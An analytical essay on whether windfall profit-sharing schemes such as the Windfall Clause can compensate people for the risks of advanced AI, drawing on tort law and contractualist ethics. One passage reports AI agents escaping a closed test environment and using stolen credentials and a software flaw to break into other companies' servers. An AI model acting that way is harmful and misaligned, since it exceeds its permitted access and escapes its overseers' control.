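# Profit-Sharing as Compensation for AI Risk: Payments That Arrive Only If AI Succeeds

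## Why people exposed to AI risk are promised a share of AI profits

Some proposals would have companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) give part of any very large profits to the public, in some versions to every person alive. Such a payment is a windfall share, which the company owes only if it earns those profits. Many supporters of windfall shares point to workers whom machines may replace, or to the inequality that would follow if a few shareholders kept all the gains. Fewer argue that AI developers owe people a share of the profits as compensation for putting everyone in some danger, perhaps as grave as human extinction.

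Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make the compensation argument in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human minds, could arrive this century, and ask what good policy would then look like. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds superintelligence and it destroys humanity, she dies too, although she had no part in the project and nobody asked her about it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Because the girl bears a chance of harm, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call this a "risk externality".

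The argument is that building superintelligence carries some risk of catastrophe, and every living person bears that risk, whether or not they take part in the project or agree to it. Because it is unfair for some people to impose a danger on others and keep all the gains, everyone should receive a "commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well".

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which claims both that the developers owe the girl something and that a share of the benefits is a suitable way to pay it. Bostrom and colleagues argue for neither claim at length. Their method does not require them to, because they ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change a policymaker's existing priorities, whatever those are, rather than defend a particular theory of fairness. A government that doesn't care about fairness can ignore the girl, but one that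 gives it some weight should want a path of AI development that provides "compensation or benefit-sharing" to everyone it endangers, which means at least every human alive at the time.

The paper puts no figure on a "commensurate" portion, but elsewhere it indicates how much there might be to share. For 5% of world output to pay every person $40,000 a year, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. The girl's share could then transform her life at little cost to anyone else, provided the good outcome comes.

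### The Risk Compensation Principle

Bostrom and colleagues think policymakers overlook risk externalities in other fields too, so they propose a general Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activities put at risk. The compensation is for "probabilistic harm". If a neighbour's blasting has a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying a $300,000 house, the homeowner bears a probabilistic harm even if the house survives. An economist might price that harm at $3,000.

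The principle applies especially when full compensation after the event is impossible or will not come. The paper gives two examples of when it is impossible: the victim is dead, or the person who did the damage lacks the funds or insurance to pay. The law usually lets people take risks and makes them pay if someone gets hurt, as when a careless driver pays a cyclist's hospital bills. This protects the cyclist only if the driver can pay and the cyclist lives to collect. If either condition fails, payment for the risk itself may be the only payment available.

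According to a footnote, compensation for risk can discourage experiments that society would want. Risky activities often benefit outsiders too, and the people who carry them out cannot charge for all of those benefits. If a government makes an inventor pay for every danger but gives no credit for the benefits to others, the inventor may face worse incentives than if the government had ignored both.

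The principle and the promise to the girl appear in consecutive paragraphs, but they fit together badly. The principle is meant above all for cases in which nobody can pay afterwards, yet the girl's benefit comes afterwards, and only if things have gone well. If superintelligence kills her, she gets nothing. If it leaves her alive but wrecks her country and ruins the developer, there may be no benefits to share when she needs help most.

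One reply is that the principle concerns compensation for running a risk, and a promise can have value when it is made, as a lottery ticket has value before the draw. On this reading, the girl's compensation is holding the promise while she is in danger, even if it later turns out to be worthless. The reply is most plausible for extinction, since no scheme can pay the dead. It is much weaker for a disaster with survivors, who could use the money but would not receive it because the promise depends on success. The promise's value to the girl also depends on whether she knows about it, since she can hardly sell it or borrow against it if she doesn't.

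The same paper also argues that most parties would gain from an "insurance-like scheme" that redistributes some of the winnings, because nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or where, and for most people an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. This scheme would protect people who end up in the wrong country or hold the wrong shares if superintelligence pays off, but it would not cover anyone against the catastrophe.

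### A tower and its neighbours

A smaller case makes the parts easier to see. A builder puts up a tower beside ten houses without asking the people who live in them. To make up for the danger, the builder promises the ten households a tenth of the profit. Suppose there are three ways for the project to end:

| What happens | Chance | Each household receives |
|---|---|---|
| The tower stands and earns $10 million | 90% | $100,000 |
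| The tower stands but loses money | 6% | Nothing |
| The tower falls on the houses and bankrupts the builder | 4% | Nothing |

Each row is an *outcome*, one way the world may turn out. A scheme's *trigger* is the condition that must be met before it pays. Here the trigger is a profit, but the builder could have chosen a different one. For example, an insurance policy triggered by the tower's collapse would pay the people under the rubble.

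The builder's offer looks generous *ex ante*, when judged by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each household has a 90% chance of $100,000, which is worth $90,000 on average. If each house is worth $500,000, a 4% chance of losing it comes to an average loss of $20,000, though this leaves out the lives of the people inside, a serious omission. *Ex post*, when the offer is judged by how each person in fact ends up, the verdict depends on the outcome. Nine times in ten the neighbours are $100,000 better off. After a collapse, a family that has lost its home, and perhaps a child, is still entitled to a tenth of the profits, but there are no profits to share.

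The two judgements are compatible because they measure different things, but someone who defends a profit share as compensation has to say which of them counts. The comparison with a falling tower also understates the danger of AI in one respect. A large enough AI disaster could destroy the courts, the insurers and the rest of the town, all of which survive when a tower falls.

### The Windfall Clause

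The best-known plan for sharing a windfall is the Windfall Clause, developed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and set out in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). AI firms would voluntarily sign a binding contract to give away part of any enormous profits they made, and they would sign it well before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The report roughly defines a windfall as annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and the share a firm gives away rises with its profits. The money would go to the benefit of humanity in general, which matters to someone in Azerbaijan because a tax on an American company would mostly benefit Americans. Without a windfall, a firm that has signed owes little or nothing, and O'Keefe and colleagues say in a footnote that the Clause does good only if the windfall arrives.

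Calling the Clause an "ex ante commitment" can mislead. A firm can bind itself years ahead, but it may pay nobody until long after the danger has passed, if it pays at all.

A firm can afford to sign the Clause because it would pay only much later, if at all. In a shorter paper also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion every year from then on. After discounting for the long wait and the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the expected cost today at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the Clause to stock options. Facebook, then a small company, granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Courts judge such decisions by what directors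 could expect at the time, so a board may lawfully commit to a huge payment that the firm will probably never owe.

Divided among eight billion people, the promise's expected present value of $650 million comes to about eight cents each. That figure assumes a 1% chance of a windfall, which was only a supposition, and a 10% discount rate, which suits a software company better than a child. But even if the chance were one in two, each person's share would be worth only about four dollars today. Because the firm will probably never have to pay, the promise costs it little ex ante and is worth little ex ante to the people who receive it.

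This would be a serious objection if the Clause's authors had offered it mainly as compensation for risk. They did not. The report gives four public reasons for the Clause:

- AI may destroy jobs, perhaps to the point where many people cannot find work at all.
- The profits may go to a small number of shareholders.
- Payments to everyone could steady society through a fast economic change.
- A firm that signs strengthens the norm that AI should serve the common good.

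The report does use the word "compensate", but for people who lose their jobs to AI through no fault of their own. A profit trigger works fairly well for them because the success that eliminates their jobs also produces the money. Exposure to catastrophe comes up once, near the end, in a remark that also appears in the shorter paper: a world of concentrated windfall profits would be undesirable partly because humanity "will have borne the risk" of the innovations behind them. The remark describes a time when humanity has already survived the danger. Its complaint, a fair one, is that a few people kept the winnings from a gamble everybody was made to join, not that the gamble injured anyone.

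The omission is a little surprising, since Dafoe and Flynn co-wrote both works. The 2020 report quotes the passage about economic turbulence from their paper with Bostrom but leaves out the girl. The Clause is a plan for what to do once the world has avoided existential and catastrophic risks, and O'Keefe was open about this. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe said that growth from AI would probably be good "if we manage to avoid existential and catastrophic risks", and added that this was almost a tautology.

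Later writers have added little to the compensation argument. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) group the usual motives for sharing AI's benefits between countries into economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics. They discuss risk as something countries might agree to reduce in exchange for benefits, but not as a reason for payment. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give five moral arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge and the injustice of the world economy. They mention "The Imposition of Risk" only in a list of further arguments they had no space to develop, noting that those affected may be owed compensation.

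Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply those five arguments to technologies that can be expected to create enormous value, and they accept that their conclusion may not apply to AI if it turns out not to be such a technology. That condition is reasonable for a claim to share in gains, because without gains there is nothing to claim. But a claim to compensation starts from a loss or a danger, so it still holds if the venture fails, and is if anything more urgent then.

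It matters to anyone designing a windfall-sharing scheme whether the share compensates people for the risk of AI or is something else that may still be worth having. A developer that has promised the share can say it has settled its debt to the girl in Azerbaijan only if the share really compensates her for the danger. If it is a dividend or a gift, she may be glad of it, but the developer still owes her for the risk.

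## Listing who is harmed, and who is paid, in each outcome

A windfall share helps an injured person only if the money comes in the outcomes that injure them. So the first step in designing or judging such a scheme is to make a table showing who is hurt in each outcome and what they would receive. The tower had three outcomes. AI could turn out in many more ways, but we can sort most of them by whether any firm earns a windfall and whether AI does serious harm by going wrong.

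| | AI does no serious harm by going wrong | AI does serious harm by going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A firm earns a windfall | AI does a translator's job better and more cheaply, and the translator cannot find other work | An AI system running a chemical plant makes an error that poisons a town, while AI firms thrive |
| No firm earns a windfall | AI disappoints its customers, and its developers go out of business | AI agents shut down power grids on several continents for months, and AI firms collapse along with their customers |

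Losing a livelihood is a serious harm too, but the translator loses it because AI works as intended, so that loss belongs with success.

It's best to list the victims before looking at what the scheme pays, because a designer who starts from the payouts will tend to think of the victims the scheme reaches. The table doesn't need probabilities yet, because an outcome that leaves injured people with nothing is a gap in the scheme even if it is unlikely.

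The disaster cell should be split into partial catastrophe and extinction. A partial catastrophe, such as the failure of the power grids, might kill a hundred million people and leave billions of survivors, many of them injured, bereaved or destitute. Extinction would leave nobody to receive compensation. A designer who groups the two together may wrongly conclude that compensation is pointless after a partial catastrophe too.

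A further case doesn't fit neatly into any cell. A firm might earn enormous profits and pay a windfall share for several years, then cause a disaster that ends both the profits and the payments when people need the money most.

### The Windfall Clause schedule

To fill in the payouts, the designer needs a rule for how much a firm owes. The Windfall Clause comes with an illustrative one, which works like income tax. Each year the firm compares its profits with world output and pays a higher rate on each successive slice. For the firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues take world output to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars, and reach their $488 billion as follows:

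| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away a little under 10% of its profits. The thresholds are very high by historical standards. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. The only existing firm that O'Keefe and colleagues found above the 0.1% line was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. They chose the $5 trillion figure to keep the illustration simple and don't present the rates as a definite proposal.

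With the schedule in hand, the payouts follow:

| Outcome | Who gets hurt | What the example firm owes for the year |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds and nothing goes wrong | Workers whom AI replaces | $488 billion |
| AI succeeds but causes an accident | Victims of the accident, as well as replaced workers | $488 billion, the same as without the accident |
| A partial catastrophe ends the profits | The dead, and survivors who are injured, bereaved or destitute | Nothing |
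| Extinction | Everyone | Nothing |
| Profits come first and a disaster ends them | As in the two disasters above | $488 billion a year until the disaster, then nothing |
| AI firms fail without a disaster | Mostly their investors and staff | Nothing |

The last column shows what the firm owes, which may be more than it pays. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten the judges and lawmakers who are supposed to hold it to its promise.

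They also acknowledge the rows with no payout. In a footnote, they limit the Clause's benefit to cases where a windfall triggers it, and add that AI may cause upheaval, including unemployment, without any windfall. They say the triggered cases might be a small part of the upheaval they expect, and recommend other measures for the rest. Elsewhere they credit the Clause with benefits that need no payout, since people may worry less about AI if they know that a firm has promised to share its winnings. That could be true, but reassurance would not cover the medical bills of someone who was later hurt.

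### How harm and profit move together

Whether a payment works as insurance depends on when it comes as well as on how large it is. Suppose someone has a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000, and holds a promise that also pays $10,000 one time in ten. The promise is worth $1,000 on average, whichever of the following is true:

- The promise pays exactly when the loss happens. The holder never ends up worse off than before.
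- The payment and the loss are unrelated, like two separate lotteries. The holder suffers the loss without the payment 9% of the time, and gets the payment without the loss another 9% of the time.
- The promise pays only when the loss does not happen. Every loss then goes unpaid, and the money comes only when the holder has lost nothing.

A windfall share pays only if AI succeeds, so it can be good insurance for a translator who loses a job in that outcome but no insurance for someone who loses a home in a disaster. An estimate of the share's average value doesn't show this difference.

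The money tends to arrive when workers replaced by AI need it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the Clause as a sort of "unemployability insurance" against a world in which AI does every job better than a person could, so retraining no longer helps. Ordinary unemployment insurance supports people between jobs with money from other people's wages. If nobody can earn a wage, the obvious source of money is the profits of the firms that own the machines. In their shorter paper, they suggest spending the money on retraining, or on paying people for useful activities that have no market yet, such as community service.

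Divided equally among eight billion people, $488 billion comes to about $61 each per year. Even if the firm's profits reached 10% of world output, which O'Keefe and colleagues find difficult to imagine, the schedule would yield about $606 each. That would matter a great deal to a very poor family, but it wouldn't replace a translator's salary in Berlin. The fund could pay displaced workers more by paying everyone else less, but then someone would have to decide who counts as displaced.

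The schedule also applies to each firm separately, so the payout depends on how concentrated the profits are. If five firms earn $1 trillion each, instead of one firm earning $5 trillion, each makes less than 0.4% of world output and owes about $7.3 billion, for a total of roughly $37 billion. The translator has lost the same job to the same technology, but the fund receives less than a tenth as much. If competition pushes prices down until no firm earns a windfall, customers get the gains and the fund gets nothing. That is reasonable for a scheme aimed mainly at extreme concentration of wealth, but it leaves a large gap in coverage if the scheme is meant to insure against unemployment.

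### Agreeing to share before anyone knows who will win

Bostrom and colleagues argue for sharing the gains from advanced AI as a kind of insurance, and their argument holds even if no one loses a job. They borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own place in it. Rawls's veil is imaginary, but people today really don't know who will win from advanced AI. Since an extra dollar matters less to the rich, most people should prefer a fairly certain modest gain to a small chance of a vast one, and agree now to share.

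A small example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000 a year, and one of them, nobody knows who, is about to receive an extra $1 million a year from AI. If every doubling of income is worth the same to them, each person's prospects are worth about as much as a guaranteed $68,000 a year. If they agree in advance to divide the million equally, each is guaranteed $150,000. Even agreeing to share only a tenth of it, close to the rate in the Clause's worked example, raises the value of each person's prospects to about $79,000.

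This agreement insures people against being on the losing side of an economic upheaval. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish "concentration", in which wealth becomes more unequal, from "permutation", in which it changes hands, so that people who are well off today may not be tomorrow. In principle, people could protect themselves by owning a little of everything. But many stakes in AI are hard to buy (the girl in Azerbaijan, for example, cannot buy shares in a private laboratory), and by the time it is obvious which ones matter, much of the growth may have gone to somebody else.

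The argument weakens as people learn who is likely to profit from AI. Someone who already owns a large part of a leading developer has less reason to agree than someone who owns none, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that some places are more likely than others to build advanced AI. The same problem applies to firms. O'Keefe and colleagues call the Clause time-sensitive because a firm that expects a windfall has more to lose by signing.

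Now suppose that AI brings the ten people a disaster instead of a million dollars, and each of them loses $40,000 of their income. Their agreement is still in force, but it pays nothing because no one has gained. Sharing gains can move money between people within an outcome, but it can't move money from an outcome in which AI succeeds to one in which it fails, which is what the victims of a general disaster would need. All ten might have gladly signed the agreement from behind the veil, even though it gave them no protection against the worst outcome.

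### Accidents while the firms thrive

When AI injures people and the firms keep earning, the money to compensate them may well exist, but a windfall share isn't specifically tied to their injuries. A break-in in July 2026 is a real but mild example. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services too. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company was meanwhile preparing to list on the stock market, which could bring its staff millions or even billions of dollars.

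If OpenAI had signed the Windfall Clause, the amount it owed would have depended on its profits, and its agents' break-in would not have increased it. With profits below the first threshold, OpenAI would have owed nothing. The Windfall Trust, one version of the plan, would treat all living people as equal beneficiaries. Hugging Face would therefore get nothing as a company, and each of its employees would receive the same amount as everyone else.

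The consequences would be worse if an accident killed people, because the dead would no longer be beneficiaries and the trust would divide the same money among the survivors, including those who had lost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is bound to be "poorly targeted" at the particular harms AI could cause.

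They are more hopeful when they answer the worry that the Clause would discourage innovation, arguing that innovation often harms the public and that the Clause tries to make firms pay for some of that harm and compensate the people who now bear it. But the schedule sets payments by a firm's profit, regardless of how much harm the firm does. A careful firm and a reckless one with the same profit owe the same amount, and if recklessness brings in more money, the reckless firm keeps most of the extra.

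In California's lawsuit over the break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta has asked a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he considers dangerous. This remedy is better targeted than a windfall share because it would apply only to a firm that had done wrong. But it would still base the payment on OpenAI's gain rather than on anyone's loss, so OpenAI would owe nothing for a dangerous practice that made no money.

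### Disasters that end the profits

In a disaster that ruins the AI firms, the windfall share is like the promise that pays only when the loss does not happen. Neither the dead nor the survivors, who need far more than $61 each, get anything. A more generous profit share would pay more in the good outcomes but nothing in this one, so the usual defence, that the scheme will be generous if all goes well, doesn't address this case. If the firm in the worked example doubled all its rates, it would owe $976 billion after a success and still nothing after a ruinous catastrophe.

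Payments could match harm better in some disasters, because some would spare the AI firms. The Clause's thresholds are percentages of world output, which O'Keefe and colleagues chose so that the schedule would keep pace with economic growth, so the thresholds would also fall if output fell. A firm that earns $2 trillion while world output is $268 trillion owes about $17 billion. If a catastrophe halved world output and the firm's profits held steady, it would owe about $144 billion, because some of its profit would now be above the 1% threshold. Survivors would then receive more when they had become poorer. This depends on the firm's profits surviving a disaster that halves its customers' incomes, which seems unlikely unless it sells something they cannot do without. If its profits fell to $100 billion, it would owe nothing.

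If the profits come before the disaster, everyone at least receives some benefit while the danger lasts. If the example firm earns $5 trillion a year for three years and then causes a catastrophe, it will have handed over about $1.46 trillion, or $183 for each of eight billion people. It owes nothing for the fourth year. But a family that loses its home will have received no more than one that loses nothing, and shareholders keep the dividends they have already taken. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow the Windfall Trust to invest for future beneficiaries, and those savings could help survivors, provided they are not mostly in AI shares, which would crash at the same moment. However, saving delays payments to people who need the money now, such as the translator.

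The danger may also come before the profits. A firm racing to build superintelligence might put all its revenue into research and report no profit in the years when it puts everyone at most risk. Under the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, people would then receive nothing during that period and would be paid only if it ended well. They consider basing the obligation on a firm's stock-market value instead, which could be high in those years, and note that this might oblige a firm to pay when it has no profits.

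In the remaining outcome, AI firms fail and no disaster follows. Investors lose their money, but they chose to take that risk and stood to profit from it. The girl in Azerbaijan made no such choice, and she ends up with neither an injury nor a payment, though she may have spent years exposed to the same danger as in every other outcome. Developers owe her nothing if they owe compensation only to people they hurt. The Risk Compensation Principle suggests that they owe it for putting her in danger, which would give her a claim, but the firms that owe her have gone out of business.

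## Deciding whether payment is owed for the risk or for the harm

Under *payment for the risk*, developers owe people for the danger itself, so the unharmed girl in Azerbaijan has a claim now, and so does everyone else alive. Under *payment for the harm*, developers owe only the people they injure, so she has no claim unless disaster comes, but a survivor of a disaster would have a very large one. The designer of a compensation scheme has to choose one or both before calculating any amounts.

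Courts mostly order payment for the harm. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) sums up the rule in negligence law as "no harm, no foul." A careless person who endangers somebody owes nothing unless an injury follows, however foreseeable and unreasonable the danger. Adar and Perry think this is unfair and would let people sue over an unreasonable risk before any injury. One remedy they propose is damages based on the size of the risk.

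Some courts already use risk to set the amount of a payment for harm. Suppose a patient is already more likely than not to die, a doctor's negligence makes death even more likely, and the patient dies. Under the ordinary standard of proof, the doctor would owe nothing, because nobody can show that the patient would probably have lived with proper care. The loss-of-chance doctrine allows partial damages, in proportion to how much of the risk came from the negligence. Pressman (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Tort Law* for extending this method to every kind of injury case. That might help someone who can't prove which firm's AI injured them. But in the medical cases, nobody collects unless the patient dies, so the doctrine does nothing for people who were put at risk but not harmed.

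### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The simplest argument for paying everyone would be that the risk itself has already harmed them. Finkelstein (2003) defended this idea in *Is Risk a Harm?*. Zhou defends a version of it in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but concedes that most later writers have rejected it.

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, uses an example to test whether being put at risk is itself a harm. Shooter creeps into the room of a sleeping housemate, Target, and plays Russian roulette with her. No bullet fires. Shooter has plainly done something wrong, but may not have harmed Target. Bowen uses a standard definition, on which an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If Target never finds out, she is no worse off, so on this definition the risk has not harmed her. If she does find out, she may be frightened or move house,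 but those harms come from the discovery.

As Bowen reconstructs it, Finkelstein's argument is that people want not to be in danger, and frustrating what they want makes their lives go worse. Bowen answers that people usually want safety as a means to something else, as a skier wants snow. Snow does nothing for a skier who never gets to ski, and safety matters to Target because she doesn't want to be shot. If someone would be just as content with a fully compensated injury as with no injury, it would seem odd for them to object to the risk once the compensation also covered anxiety and caution. Bowen grants that a few people may want safety for its own sake, and that risk might harm them. But Shooter acted wrongly even if Target isn't one of them, so harm can't be what made the act wrong.

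Another defence, from the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, is that risk takes away options. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker who misses them all has still had fewer safe places to step. Bowen replies that it would be wrong to play roulette with a baby, who has no such choices to lose, or with Target, who was asleep. Rowe also argues against counting risk as harm in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, starting from a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without the pedestrian ever noticing.

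Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, distinguishes risk as the rate at which similar people come to harm from risk as the degree to which somebody believes that harm will come, and holds that only the second kind can set back a person's welfare. There is no such rate for superintelligence, because nobody has built it before. There are only estimates, which differ enormously, so the size of the girl's supposed injury would depend on whose estimate one used.

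Her position is much like Target's. She has never heard of AI, and if all goes well she will have lost nothing she could point to. Bowen seems right that the risk hasn't harmed her, but someone may still owe her something. Target could fairly demand an apology from Shooter, and perhaps some money, without having lost anything. Bowen's argument does remove the easy way of setting the payment. If a risk were a harm, the homeowner next to the blasting would already be $3,000 worse off, and that would be the sum owed. If it is a wrong that leaves the homeowner no worse off, the right sum might be higher or lower.

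### Nozick on risky acts

If everyone has a right not to be put in danger without consenting, driving to work violates the rights of everybody along the road. Robert Nozick took up this problem in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of individual rights and a minimal state. His solution, as Hayenhjelm describes it in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, is that people may do something risky if they commit beforehand to fully compensate anyone it later harms. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened.

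Both this arrangement and the Windfall Clause involve a binding promise now to pay later, but Nozick's driver promises to pay if something goes wrong, while a firm that signs the Clause promises to pay if things go extremely well. To earn permission on Nozick's terms, a developer would have to promise to fully compensate everyone hurt in an AI disaster and have the means to do so, but nobody could make that promise about extinction.

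Nozick recognised that people may dread an injury even when they are certain of full compensation for it, and called this "free-floating fear". His solution works only if compensation can put everything right. Hayenhjelm's main objection is that compensation offered in advance can't do this.

### What could be justified to each person

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if no set of rules that everyone could reasonably accept would allow it. This view doesn't assume a right against every risk. People object on their own behalf, and many small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

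This is harder to apply when nobody knows who the victim will be. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers a case in which parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and maim people on the ground. Ten million people live under the flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit during their lifetime. About ten of them will be injured, and the chance that all ten million escape is less than one in 20,000.

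*Ex ante contractualists* consider each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. They allow flying because a one-in-a-million chance of injury is a smaller burden than never being able to fly. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) shows the appeal of this view with cases of mass vaccination in which every child faces the same odds. In a large population, it may be almost certain that a few children will do badly. But the programme can be treated as a separate gamble for each child, and if each gamble is in that child's interest, it is hard to see who could complain.

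The people under the flight paths have more to complain about, because they run the risk and get none of the benefit. Frick calls such cases "competitive at the ex ante stage". If advanced AI would bring the girl in Azerbaijan cheap medicine or a windfall share, her prospects might improve overall, like a vaccinated child's. Otherwise she bears the risk without benefiting, like the people under the flight paths.

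*Ex post contractualists* give full weight to the complaint of whoever will be harmed, even if nobody can yet identify that person. Someone who loses an arm in a flying accident has a stronger complaint than someone who misses a holiday because flying is banned, so these contractualists would ban flying unless victims received enough compensation to answer their complaint.

Endörfer accepts that both views can justify some compensation, since it improves the prospects of everyone at risk and helps those who are hit. But he objects that the ex ante view can't explain why the injured should receive the full cost of their injuries, rather than everyone at risk receiving a small sum beforehand. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses his left arm to falling debris, and $500,000 would fully make up for it. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hit and nothing to anyone else, or they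 could give everybody under the flight paths 50 cents beforehand and pay the injured nothing more. Either scheme is worth 50 cents per person in advance and costs about $5 million in total. Someone who cares only about the average payout has no reason to prefer either scheme, and should choose the advance payment if it rises to a dollar. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his 50 cents. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

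A windfall share can leave Jeb even worse off. Suppose the airlines pay 50 cents to everyone *except* the people hit by debris. This lowers the average value per person by only a tiny fraction of a cent, so anyone who judges the scheme by averages has little reason to object. A windfall share works in much the same way when a disaster ruins the developer, because the people harmed then receive nothing.

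Endörfer considers several replies on behalf of the ex ante view. One is that Jeb may have a claim to help because he is badly hurt and others can help him cheaply. If that help is worth as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists could allow flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main attraction, which is that it forbids less. If the help covers only hospital care, Jeb is left far worse off than he need be. Another reply is that people might worry about ending up like Jeb without compensation, but a few more cents could make up for such a small worry. Paying everyone 50 cents and also paying the injured $500,000 doesn't solve the problem either, since someone who judges by expected value would be just as satisfied with a dollar for everyone and nothing extra for the injured.

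### The best ex ante reply

The most promising defence is that people are cautious, because money matters more to somebody who has just lost a livelihood. Endörfer answers that the airlines could raise the cash payment until even cautious people preferred it. He is right, and the increase can be small. Suppose Jeb's farm and future earnings are worth $1 million, the injury is as bad for him as losing half of that, and every halving or doubling of wealth matters equally to him. Then 69 cents makes up for a one-in-a-million chance of an uncompensated injury. Endörfer's own illustration uses a $10,000 payment, which would cost $100 billion for ten million people.

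But for the same 69 cents a head, the airlines could insure everyone for $500,000, at an average cost of 50 cents each, and hand out the other 19 cents in cash. Every cautious person under the flight paths would prefer that to 69 cents in cash, and the airlines would pay no more on average. Likewise, spending 50 cents of any larger cash payment on insurance would give everybody at risk better prospects. Each of them can therefore reasonably reject a scheme that pays only cash. Endörfer says an ex ante contractualist can't show this.

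On cost, Endörfer points out that when many people fund a scheme, none of them can complain much about paying slightly more for the cash version. That doesn't answer this argument, in which the complaint comes from the people at risk, who could have had something better for the same money. He also notes that there may be more victims than expected, but with ten million separate risks the number shouldn't be far off unless the original estimate was badly wrong.

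So the callousness objection doesn't defeat the ex ante view where insurance is possible. But while this reply explains why a good scheme would cover Jeb, it gives him no further claim after the accident if everyone has already agreed to a cash-only scheme. It also relies on money being more useful to people after the injury than before, which is true of a lost arm but not of death. Someone with no family to provide for would sensibly take the cash while alive rather than leave a larger sum to an estate. For lethal risks, then, the ex ante view supports paying people for the risk, early enough for them to spend the money.

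Endörfer's version of the ex post view has a gap when applied to AI, because it gives a victim's complaint full weight only if somebody is nearly certain to suffer. If each of eight billion people has a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI accident, about 8,000 of them will die. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone, the expected toll is also 8,000, but the victims' complaints don't get full weight because probably nobody will die. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls that toll "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

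An ex post contractualist would normally forbid the accidents, because somebody is sure to die. Endörfer's rule doesn't automatically forbid the gamble with extinction, because the most likely result is that nobody dies. Even a 10% chance of extinction is far from near-certain, and Endörfer leaves open how far to discount the victims' complaints in such cases. This may not be a fault in his paper, since he is writing about routine activities such as flying, whereas Frick is writing about large one-off risks. But it means we can't simply apply his conclusion to superintelligence.

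### Repairing a wrong and justifying a risk

Hayenhjelm's doubt about Nozick comes from separating using compensation to repair a wrong after the event from using it to justify a risk before anyone takes it. Hayenhjelm argues that compensation can repair a wrong, though not with money alone, and that it mostly fails to justify a risk.

Two examples show that repairing a harm takes more than covering the loss. The members of a student dining club wreck a restaurant every year and pay generously for the damage. A child breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner their entire seashell collection. The shells are worth far less than the gramophone, yet only the child has made amends. Hayenhjelm calls the child's offer *apologetic compensation* because it accepts responsibility, expresses regret and shows that the child means not to do it again. The students' payment is non-apologetic and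 is in effect the price of wrecking restaurants.

Compensation offered before taking a risk can only be non-apologetic, since a person who regretted the act wouldn't go ahead with it. The offer may tempt people to agree, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable if they haven't agreed. A firm that signs away part of its future profits while it builds superintelligence is therefore not making amends. Its pledge is closer to the dining club's deposit for breakages, except that the firm pays only if the harm doesn't happen.

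Hayenhjelm also separates the wrong of exposing people to a danger from the wrong of injuring some of them, and thinks that apologetic compensation could address either one afterwards. If a developer risked everyone's lives and no one was harmed, it could admit that it had no right to do so, stop, and pay people to show that it was sincere. The money could even come from a windfall. But a developer that pays people while starting work on a more dangerous system is behaving like the students.

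Compensation works well for a more modest purpose. When everyone has agreed to a project but some people bear more of the danger, such as those who live beside a nuclear power station, paying them extra can make the arrangement fair. This might suit a town next to a risky AI facility, provided that people had first agreed to the facility.

### What money can replace

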